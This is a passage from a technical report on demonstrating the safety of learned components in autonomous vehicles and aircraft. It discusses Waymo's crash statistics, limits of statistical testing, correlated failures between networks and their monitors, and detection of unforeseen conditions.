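| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent lower |

The evidence on injuries is strong, and not all of it comes from Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles, up to the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer that caused injury or death. The mileage figures came from Waymo, because no US rule requires companies to publish them.

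Injuries fell partly because the vehicle was empty in nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in that study, so fewer people were at risk. But empty vehicles can't explain the lower overall crash rate or Waymo's airbag figures, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

There is much less evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

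The longer record is close to being informative, but it includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news article, describes one in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. As a rough check, its published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. The 95 per cent upper limit for three events is 7.75, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate of 21 for these crashes. The limit for fatal crashes alone depends on how many of the three were fatal. It would be 1.7 if one was, just below the human rate for fatal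 crashes, 2.3 if two were, just above it, and 2.9 if all three were. The conclusion about deaths therefore depends on whether a single crash was fatal, and on a human rate from slightly different places and years.

None of these figures is a failure rate for a learned component, because they include crashes that other people caused and leave out network errors that another part of the car, or another driver, corrected in time. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five. An authority would have to decide which of these crashes count as dangerous failures before it could compare the record with a target.

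The record also applies only to Waymo's operating domain. The comparison covers cities that get little snow and leaves out freeways. In May, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its vehicles handle construction sites. Its good record on city streets could not have shown whether they handled those sites safely.

### Miles driven with earlier software

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo says it pools them because smaller groups of miles would give less certain results and because recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling makes sense for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, with its own tests and safety case.

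Like Littlewood, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles with each release before replacing it. Even if there were no deaths, this would show only that the release's fatal crash rate was below about 30 per 100 million miles, around 14 times the human rate. None of those miles would count as evidence for the next release.

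Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry over some of the evidence from one version of a system to another. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. The assessor then states how confident they are that version B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed with B |
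|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | 170 million |

A 1 per cent doubt about an update therefore requires more than a quarter as much testing as the original. At 80 per cent confidence in the update, B needs more miles than A did, even though A's record is evidence for B. This is because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence that A met its design target, but knows B only by comparison with A. The assessor would do better to use any separate evidence that B meets the target.

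More driving with the old version, A, can even make matters worse. After an extremely long clean record, the most likely explanation is that A is close to perfect. That is little evidence of whether the update, B, introduced a serious fault, so the small doubt about B comes to dominate the calculation.

High confidence in an updated network is hard to justify, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Developers sometimes point instead to a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automation. Zhao and colleagues consider that trend useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

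### How far the evidence reaches

Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 11 million hours, assuming an illustrative average speed of 25 miles per hour. The next table gives the failure rate that each record could support with 95 per cent confidence if it contained no dangerous failures and came entirely from one unchanged version.

| Evidence | Upper limit per hour |
|---|---|
| 300,000 real hours | 10⁻⁵ |
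| Simulated rate of 10⁻⁹, checked against 300,000 real hours | 10⁻⁵ |
| 300,000 real hours and 90 per cent prior confidence | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 11 million real hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 11 million real hours and 90 per cent prior confidence | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even the most favourable combination falls short of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 70. It would just meet the taxiing aircraft's target of 10⁻⁷, but 1,000 aircraft that each taxi for 200 hours a year would take over 50 years to accumulate the required hours. The evidence so far supports those who doubt that testing can demonstrate ultra-low failure rates. For targets around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, though, a large fleet and a well-founded prior can make an otherwise impossible test feasible.

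Two kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Developers could publish the failure rates that their simulators predict for events too rare to have been seen yet, then compare them with the rates observed as the fleet grows. If predictions of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ kept proving accurate for different systems, trusting a simulator one or two orders of magnitude further would be more reasonable, though a prediction of 10⁻⁹ would remain an extrapolation. Authorities could also record how many approved learned components later met their targets, which would give assessors an empirical basis for their prior confidence. Both would take years and require companies to share data that most now keep private.

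Designers who can't wait can pair the network with a monitor, so that neither has to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. This works only if the two don't tend to fail together.

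## Whether the learned part and its monitor fail together

A monitored system fails dangerously when the network makes a dangerous error and the monitor misses it. If a failure of the switch or the brakes also counts as a miss, the failure rate of the whole system is

network's failure rate × chance of a miss, given that the network has failed

The rate at which the whole system fails is the rate of dangerous errors in the learned part multiplied by the fraction of those errors that the monitor misses. This holds for any system, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Suppose the taxiing network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. The system then fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is its target.

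Now suppose that the monitor looks for the painted line through the network's own camera. A tenth of the network's errors happen because a low sun dazzles the camera, and the monitor misses all of these, as well as one in 1,000 of the others. Its chance of a miss is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1

and the system fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target. Engineers who tested the monitor by itself would probably not notice, since dazzle causes an error only once in 100,000 hours.

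Testers could instead test the monitor only on the occasions when the network fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, they would need to see it catch about 3,000 errors in a row. At one error per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, the same time it would take to test the whole system against its target. Provoking errors is much faster, and Cofer's team did so by taking a network trained on morning pictures and running it in the afternoon. But a good record on provoked errors applies in service only if the errors that arise naturally are no harder for the monitor to catch.

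### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Engineers met this problem long before neural networks, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli work through a system with three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the probability that the system fails in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

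In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately from one specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

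Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both.

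*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies instead of the students. The agents wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Test inputs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
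| Number expected if independent | About 126 | 115 |

Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 of the million inputs for a single program by an AI agent to 131 for a group of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, more than a typical single program. An approver who knew only the average improvement could not tell whether the group on the aircraft was one of those that never failed.

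The usual explanation, which dates from the 1980s and is summarised in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failure rises from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent.

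The general formula is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that a program developed in the same way as A would fail on a given input, and θ_B is the same for B. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. A good monitor should therefore tend to fail on different inputs than the network does.

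Nobody can measure the covariance well enough to support a claim of an ultra-low failure rate. Suppose each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 100-year test would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never confirm independence at ultra-low failure rates, although they can refute it where failures are common enough to count.

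### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

The best reply to Butler and Finelli is Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). It grew out of Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two separate systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

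Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. They consider the probability, p_B, that channel B, the simple one, is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. p_B is the share of systems with a dangerous fault among all those that engineers might have built and checked in the same way.

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so a system failure requires both that channel A fails and that B is imperfect.
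2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it, so A's failure on today's input does not make a fault in B any more likely.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is wrong because the same hard input can make both channels fail. A hard input can trigger a fault in an imperfect B, but the second step already allows for the worst case, and no input can add a fault to a finished program.

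For a monitor that watches a continuously running component, the corresponding limit is

system rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the component's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. With the taxiing network's F_A of 10⁻⁴ and a P_B of 10⁻³, the product F_A × P_B already equals the target of 10⁻⁷, so M would have to be zero. Halving P_B would allow M to be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁸.

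Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. Guidelines for aircraft systems already suggest something similar, that a Level C component with a Level A monitor can serve a Level A function.

The formula still depends on what an assessor believes. An assessor who sees the network fail in testing may doubt whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less too. For pairs like Sizewell B's, Littlewood and Rushby cover such doubts with a separate allowance for common causes, C. In their example, p_A is 10⁻³, p_B is 10⁻² and C is 10⁻⁵, which gives a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Half of this comes from C, and improving either channel would not reduce that half. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby think that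 careful design of monitored aircraft systems can make M much smaller than 10⁻⁵, but someone still has to justify the figure.

### What the claim demands of the monitor

To support a claim of possible perfection, developers have to keep the monitor very simple, verify it formally, or preferably do both. If the monitor fails any of the final tests, they must abandon the claim and replace the monitor entirely. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, applies the same result to programs that must never miss a deadline. Their simple channel contains only the critical tasks, starts them at fixed times and never interrupts one to run another, so engineers can calculate its worst-case timing. The full-featured channel has none of these restrictions, and its engineers rely on measured running times.

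The monitor also has to check the right thing. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This rule was probably there to prevent false alarms, according to Littlewood and Rushby, but it made the monitor's warning depend on the equipment the monitor was meant to check.

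In another case they describe, a monitor worked exactly as specified. An American Airlines A300 stalled repeatedly in 1997 and rolled so fast that the monitor treated the readings as faulty, because its designers had assumed the aircraft would never roll faster than 40 degrees per second. The monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

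How well a rule matches events in the outside world varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby measure it as a reliability and exclude it from the claim of perfection. The taxiing monitor might be perfect at commanding the brakes whenever its position reading passes a threshold, but the reading can be wrong. The chance of a miss is therefore at most P_B plus the chance that the reading is badly wrong when the network fails. If both are 10⁻³, the system fails at up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the target. The chance of a badly wrong reading is again a conditional probability, but it concerns a position sensor, whose errors engineers understand much better than a network's.

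The result does not help when the monitor is also learned. Suppose the monitor is a second network that judges whether the camera picture is too strange to trust. It will certainly misjudge some pictures, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the limit is no better than the first network's own failure rate. Such a monitor may still catch many errors, but an approver would have to measure how many of the first network's real failures it catches.

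### How often networks make the same errors

The cleanest measurements of shared errors come from Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, 2021). They trained pairs of small image classifiers and calculated the correlation, ρ, between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both networks have the same error rate p, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). The last column of the table is calculated from this formula.

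| Pictures | Training data | Average accuracy | ρ | Second wrong if first is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Same | 91% | 0.71 | 74% |
| Handwritten letters | Separate | 90% | 0.58 | 62% |
| Animals and vehicles | Same | 72% | 0.74 | 81% |
| Animals and vehicles | Separate | 66% | 0.65 | 77% |

Giving the two networks different layouts or starting weights had almost no effect on how much their errors coincided. On the pictures they classified most confidently, their errors coincided almost perfectly even when they were trained on separate data, possibly because some of those pictures were mislabeled. A monitor that accepts an output whenever two networks confidently agree would miss such errors.

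These were simple networks with high error rates, and when two networks are both wrong they can give different answers, which a comparison would catch. But the correlation between their failures would have to be tiny for multiplying their failure probabilities to be accurate. If each network fails with a small probability p and the correlation is ρ, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p², so even a correlation of 0.01 limits the improvement over a single network to a factor of 100. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

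There is similar evidence from AI models that write programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models solved 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs improved results by less than half as much as they would have if the programs' errors had been independent. The paper also cites findings that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. If camera networks behave similarly, better networks would fail less often but be worse at checking each other.

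In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a network to find runways in simulated landing pictures and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. The network made an error on about a fifth of the pictures. The researchers then added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the pictures and compared three monitors.

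One monitor checked for unusual patterns inside the network, but the disturbances disrupted both the monitor and the network, so it added little protection. A second, simpler monitor did better by measuring properties of the picture itself, such as brightness and how many edges were visible. The third checked the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. Engineers can verify such rules, but this monitor could not detect a disturbed picture because the aircraft was still where it should be. The taxiing monitor avoids this problem by checking for the result of a bad estimate, an aircraft too far from the line.

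In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor tracked the objects that a driving network reported and raised an alarm if, for example, a nearby pedestrian suddenly vanished. In 100 difficult scenarios the network failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in normal driving. It therefore missed about 6 per cent of the failures, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the network failed once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed 6 per cent of those failures, the system would fail about 6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. One of the two misses happened because the monitor's written specification did not cover the situation, so even a flawless implementation of it would have missed the failure.

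### Different data, sensors and physics

Designers can try to make the monitor fail under different conditions than the network does. The next table shows four ways of doing this for the taxiing aircraft.

| What differs | What can still defeat both | Measured effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Layout or starting weights | Gaps in the training data, wrong labels, a bad picture | Almost none |
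| Training data | A bad picture, scenes that are hard for any network | ρ falls from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters |
| Camera or viewpoint | Low sun, worn paint, fresh tar | Larger, but still far from independence |
| Physical principle, such as satellite positioning | A wrong map, a power failure, an obstruction | No comparable measurement |

The third row draws on another experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained up to five networks on views of the same three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more than separate training data did, though not enough to approach independence. They also tried penalising shared errors during training, which could bring the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

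Designers who combine several detectors can at least choose ones that complement each other. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures how many objects at least one detector gets right and how many they all get right. Suppose two detectors view a scene containing a person that both find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Any way of combining their answers will get one or two of the three objects right. No combination can recover the dog, so errors common to all the detectors limit what voting can achieve.

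The most promising remedy is a monitor that relies on a different physical principle from the learned part. Nuclear engineers already build protection systems whose channels measure different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. For the taxiing aircraft, a monitor that uses satellite positioning does not depend on light or paint, so it should be no more likely to fail when the network's pictures are hardest to interpret.

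Even so, a hangar can block satellite signals at the same spot where its shadow falls beside the centreline. The monitor also needs a map to relate a satellite position to the centreline. If developers used the same map to label the network's training pictures, an error in it would cause errors in both the network and the monitor. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* reports a failure of this kind in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly independent checks imported the same table of constants, so both always used the same meaning for each status code. The errors were found only when someone checked the catalogue's own definitions.

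Engineers can remove many shared causes of failure by giving the monitor its own power supply, computer and survey of the centreline. They find these causes by tracing what each part depends on, so the estimate of M doesn't include any cause they miss.

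## Whether behaviour stays predictable in unforeseen conditions

Engineers can trace the power supplies and maps that a network and its monitor share, but not an influence that nobody has thought to look for. An approver therefore has to decide how far evidence from known conditions applies to unforeseen ones.

How well test evidence predicts behaviour in unforeseen conditions depends on what has changed. The evidence carries over fairly well to a new mix of tested conditions, such as when an airline moves the taxiing aircraft to an airport where a low sun is ten times as common. It carries over less well to fog thicker than any in the tests, and hardly at all to something nobody thought of, such as a seam of fresh tar.

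### Known effects at unusual strength

A sensitivity bound limits how far a network's output can move when its input changes:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here f(x) is the network's estimate for picture x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two pictures, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. L is a constant called a Lipschitz constant. Engineers can calculate a safe value for L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. The result is often far too large. For example, ten layers that can each double a difference give 1,024, even if no change in a real picture is doubled by every layer.

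Suppose, for illustration, that pictures have 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and that L is 0.1 metres.

| Change in the picture | Pixels affected | Change in each | Distance | Estimate can move by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 m |
| Seam of tar beside the line | 200 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.7 m |
| Fog | 10,000 | 0.3 | 30 | 3 m |

The bound rules out an error of half a metre from noise, but not from tar or fog. Training the network to have a much smaller L would not solve this, because the estimate has to change when the aircraft moves. If a sideways shift of one metre changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance between the pictures is 10, and a network that reports the full metre must have an L of at least 0.1. The bound then can't rule out a one-metre error from a disturbance that changes the picture by the same amount.

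Resistance to small disturbances is little reason to expect resistance to fog or a new runway marking. Fog removes information, and no network can find a line that has vanished from the picture. A new marking adds a feature that looks like valid information. Even small disturbances cause errors if someone chooses them to mislead the network. A National Academies committee reported in 2025 that networks had not got much beyond 70 per cent accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such disturbances.

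Graded corruption tests are more informative about fog. Testers start with pictures whose correct answers are known, add fog, blur or glare in steps, and record the error at each step. If the taxiing network's error stays within half a metre down to a simulated visibility of 200 metres and the network fails at 150, the designers can justify an operating limit somewhat above 200. The results don't support a claim about fog thicker than any tested, because errors don't always grow steadily. For example, a network could follow a fading line quite well and then suddenly switch to the edge of the grass.

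The system can often measure how strong an effect is during operation by checking each picture against the domain's limits on brightness and contrast. Cima and colleagues also use entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. They warn that brightening a dark picture until it falls within the limits does not restore the missing detail.

EASA's research project MLEAP compared several ways of checking robustness. In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report from May 2024, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues rate three kinds of method. The views are those of the project's members, not EASA's. The members were Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory and Numalis, which makes a formal verification tool.

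| What to check | Statistical tests | Formal proof | Field trials and expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model under ordinary variation | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in unusual cases | Suitable | Possible, combined with statistical tests | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
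| Whether the method scales | Yes, by sampling | Only locally | Needs people |

Belkacem and colleagues found that, except for networks with few inputs, most of the robustness properties tools can verify hold only near a particular input. They recommend combining methods, which seems right, but no combination in the table covers a kind of fog that is missing from both the test data and the statement to be proved.

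### A changed mix of known conditions

If only the mix changes, a short calculation limits the damage. Suppose condition i makes up a share sᵢ of testing and tᵢ of service, and the component fails in it with probability pᵢ. If no condition is more than w times as common in service as in testing, then tᵢ ≤ w × sᵢ for every condition, and

Σ tᵢpᵢ ≤ w × Σ sᵢpᵢ

The failure rate therefore rises by a factor of at most w. After 100,000 independent taxi runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run. If w is 10, the limit in service is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per run.

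The full tenfold rise is unlikely but possible. Suppose low sun made up 1 per cent of the test runs and makes up 10 per cent at the new airport. The tests included only 1,000 low-sun runs, so the network might fail in 0.3 per cent of such runs. If it never fails in any other condition, its overall failure probability rises from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Testers could restore the original limit with 900,000 more failure-free runs in the old mix, or with 9,000 more in low sun.

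*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a procedure for this that tracks the operational profile in service. A condition that makes up a share tᵢ of service and has passed nᵢ tests contributes tᵢ/(nᵢ + 2) to the estimated risk. In the example, low sun contributes about 10⁻⁴ and everything else together about 10⁻⁵, so the next tests should be in low sun. Testers can add tests until the risk returns to its old level, or use a fixed number of tests to lower it as far as possible.

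Testers can also re-weight their existing results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. The paper notes that re-weighting changes the statistical significance of the results. In the example, the estimate for the new airport would depend heavily on the 1,000 low-sun runs, no matter how many runs were done in other conditions.

If a condition never occurred in testing, its share is zero, so w is infinite and there is no w-fold limit. The calculation also assumes that the failure probability within each condition stays the same, but a low sun over wet concrete may be much harder for the network than a low sun over dry asphalt. Defining conditions more narrowly makes this assumption more plausible but usually makes w larger, because narrow conditions vary more in frequency from place to place.

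The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then used at another hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate goes up.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

For effects that nobody listed, engineers can at least estimate how often new ones turn up. The method goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose engineers log every unusual event in 10,000 hours of taxiing, and 40 kinds of event appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate of new kinds is

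40 / 10,000 = 0.004 per hour

or one new kind about every 250 hours. To see why this works, imagine setting aside one hour of the log at random. If no hour contains two of the 40 events, the chance that this hour contains a kind of event found nowhere else in the log is 40 in 10,000. The next hour of taxiing is in almost the same position, since it too is a fresh hour to compare with everything logged so far.

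Software testers use the estimate to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which runs a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs. Here, a "kind" is a path through the code. In one test, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 × 10⁻⁶ after 12 hours and 8 × 10⁻⁷ after a day.

The estimate measures how often new kinds of event will occur, but not how dangerous they will be. The next new kind of event on the taxiway could be a harmless catering truck or a marking that causes the network to steer the aircraft into the grass. Suppose the log contains 400 kinds of event and the network handled all of them without a dangerous failure. If new kinds are no more dangerous than old ones, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.75 per cent of them would cause a dangerous failure. That upper limit is equivalent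 to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, 300 times the taxiing target. But an event too rare to appear in 10,000 hours is probably rare in the training data too, so new kinds may well be more dangerous than old ones.

The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. If engineers treat every tar seam as a separate kind, they will find many kinds that appear only once, but if they treat all surface marks as one kind, even a very misleading seam won't count as new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses a related problem by estimating how much of a system's operation falls under conditions with too few test examples, or none. This is a better guide for an approver, because one picture of a foggy night is hardly more useful than none.

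Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop testing. In recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10 per cent. These agents failed far more often than an aircraft component could be allowed to. But if a component has never failed, any failure would be of a new kind, so the method can't give a lower limit than the usual 3/n for n tests without a failure.

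The method also works if developers test on a different mix of tasks from the one in service, as long as they know the ratio between the two mixes and it never exceeds some value B. If B is 10, they could choose 90 per cent of the tests however they liked, provided the other 10 per cent followed the mix in service. Li and colleagues rely on the fact that the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testers see more kinds. They write that the problem would be "hopeless" if that chance could change arbitrarily from one test to the next.

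The rate at which a vehicle meets unforeseen hazards may fall very slowly as engineers find and fix them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare hazards, finding enough of them may be too expensive. Suppose there are a million kinds of hazard, and each occurs once in 100 million hours. A vehicle then meets one of them about every 100 hours. Engineers who fix every hazard that turns up in 10,000 hours of testing will have fixed about 100 of the million, leaving the rate almost unchanged.

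The same problem affects claims that a data set is complete. Belkacem and colleagues explain that measuring completeness objectively requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data should cover. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and none of the methods they tried could isolate even some of them. Almost no tools exist for the purpose. The available methods gave only "fuzzy" information, which the project found useful for tables of numbers and for images but not for recorded speech. A claim of completeness is therefore best understood as relative to a list that someone wrote.

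### Changing what should not matter

Testers can look for unwanted sensitivities without knowing the correct output for an image, by changing something that should make no difference and checking that the output stays the same. For the taxiing network, they might digitally remove the runway edge lights, turn the grass brown or move a shadow to the other side of the line. If removing the lights shifts the estimate by a metre, the network has been relying on the lights.

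Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) tested a driving network with realistic image transformations and examined how the new images affected its output and its neuron coverage, the share of its units that the tests activate. Researchers had proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for the structural coverage used for hand-written software, but activating a unit doesn't show that the network responds to the right feature. Zheng and colleagues consider tests based mainly on measures such as neuron coverage to be limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

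Engineers can also generate pictures that produce an especially strong response in the network. Cima and colleagues suggest that this might reveal, for example, that a classifier recognises helicopters by a brand logo. They warn of confirmation bias, since engineers can generate as many pictures as they like and may notice mainly the ones that fit their expectations.

Another option is to search for inputs that trigger unintended behaviour, since reviewers can't find it by tracing code. In the 2022 conference talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer warned that a new input may activate the network in a way that no training input did and lead to a dangerous output.

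Fremont, Chiu and colleagues had already tried such a search in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They tested an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway, the same task as in the taxiing example. They described families of runway scenarios in a special programming language, ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane and looked for failures. They then used the results to retrain the network, which removed several kinds of failure and improved performance overall.

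The search can find a bad combination of clouds and time of day, but it can't find a problem with tar seams if the simulator doesn't include them. The test for automated cars in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) probably has the same limit. It estimates a crash rate and also exposes the car to natural and deliberately difficult traffic to find failures that predefined scenarios would miss. It can find failures caused by other drivers' surprising behaviour, but not those caused by a kind of vehicle that nobody modelled.

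A proof tool can check every input in a region if the network is small. Cofer (2023) reports such an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also revealed an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

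Fault injection comes closest to testing effects that the designers didn't list, if someone else chooses the faults. Suppose an independent team draws 300 effects at random from pilots' and airports' incident reports, such as a camera knocked two degrees out of line or a late video frame. If the system stays within its limits every time, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the effects in those reports would push it outside them. The designers must not see the list beforehand, for the same reason that developers must not train on the test set. The result doesn't cover effects that have never led to a report.

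### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If engineers can't list every effect in advance, the system might still be able to recognise unfamiliar pictures. A detector scores how familiar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) divides the detectors that work with an existing image classifier into four groups.

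The simplest detectors use only the classifier's output. For example, they might treat a picture as familiar if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 97 per cent, and as unfamiliar if no category gets more than 30 per cent. A second group first trims extreme values inside the network or ignores its weaker connections, then computes a similar score.

Feature-based detectors measure how far a picture is from the training data in the network's internal representation. If the training pictures average 10 on some internal feature with a standard deviation of 2, a picture that scores 18 is four standard deviations away. The widely used Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to all the features together and allows for the correlations between them. Hybrid detectors use both the features and the network's outputs.

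A taxiing network outputs a distance and an angle, not a category, so a feature-based detector would suit it better than one that relies on category scores. An autoencoder is another option. This is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. Cofer's taxiing demonstration included such a detector, but Cima and colleagues note that the team did not trust it to enforce safety.

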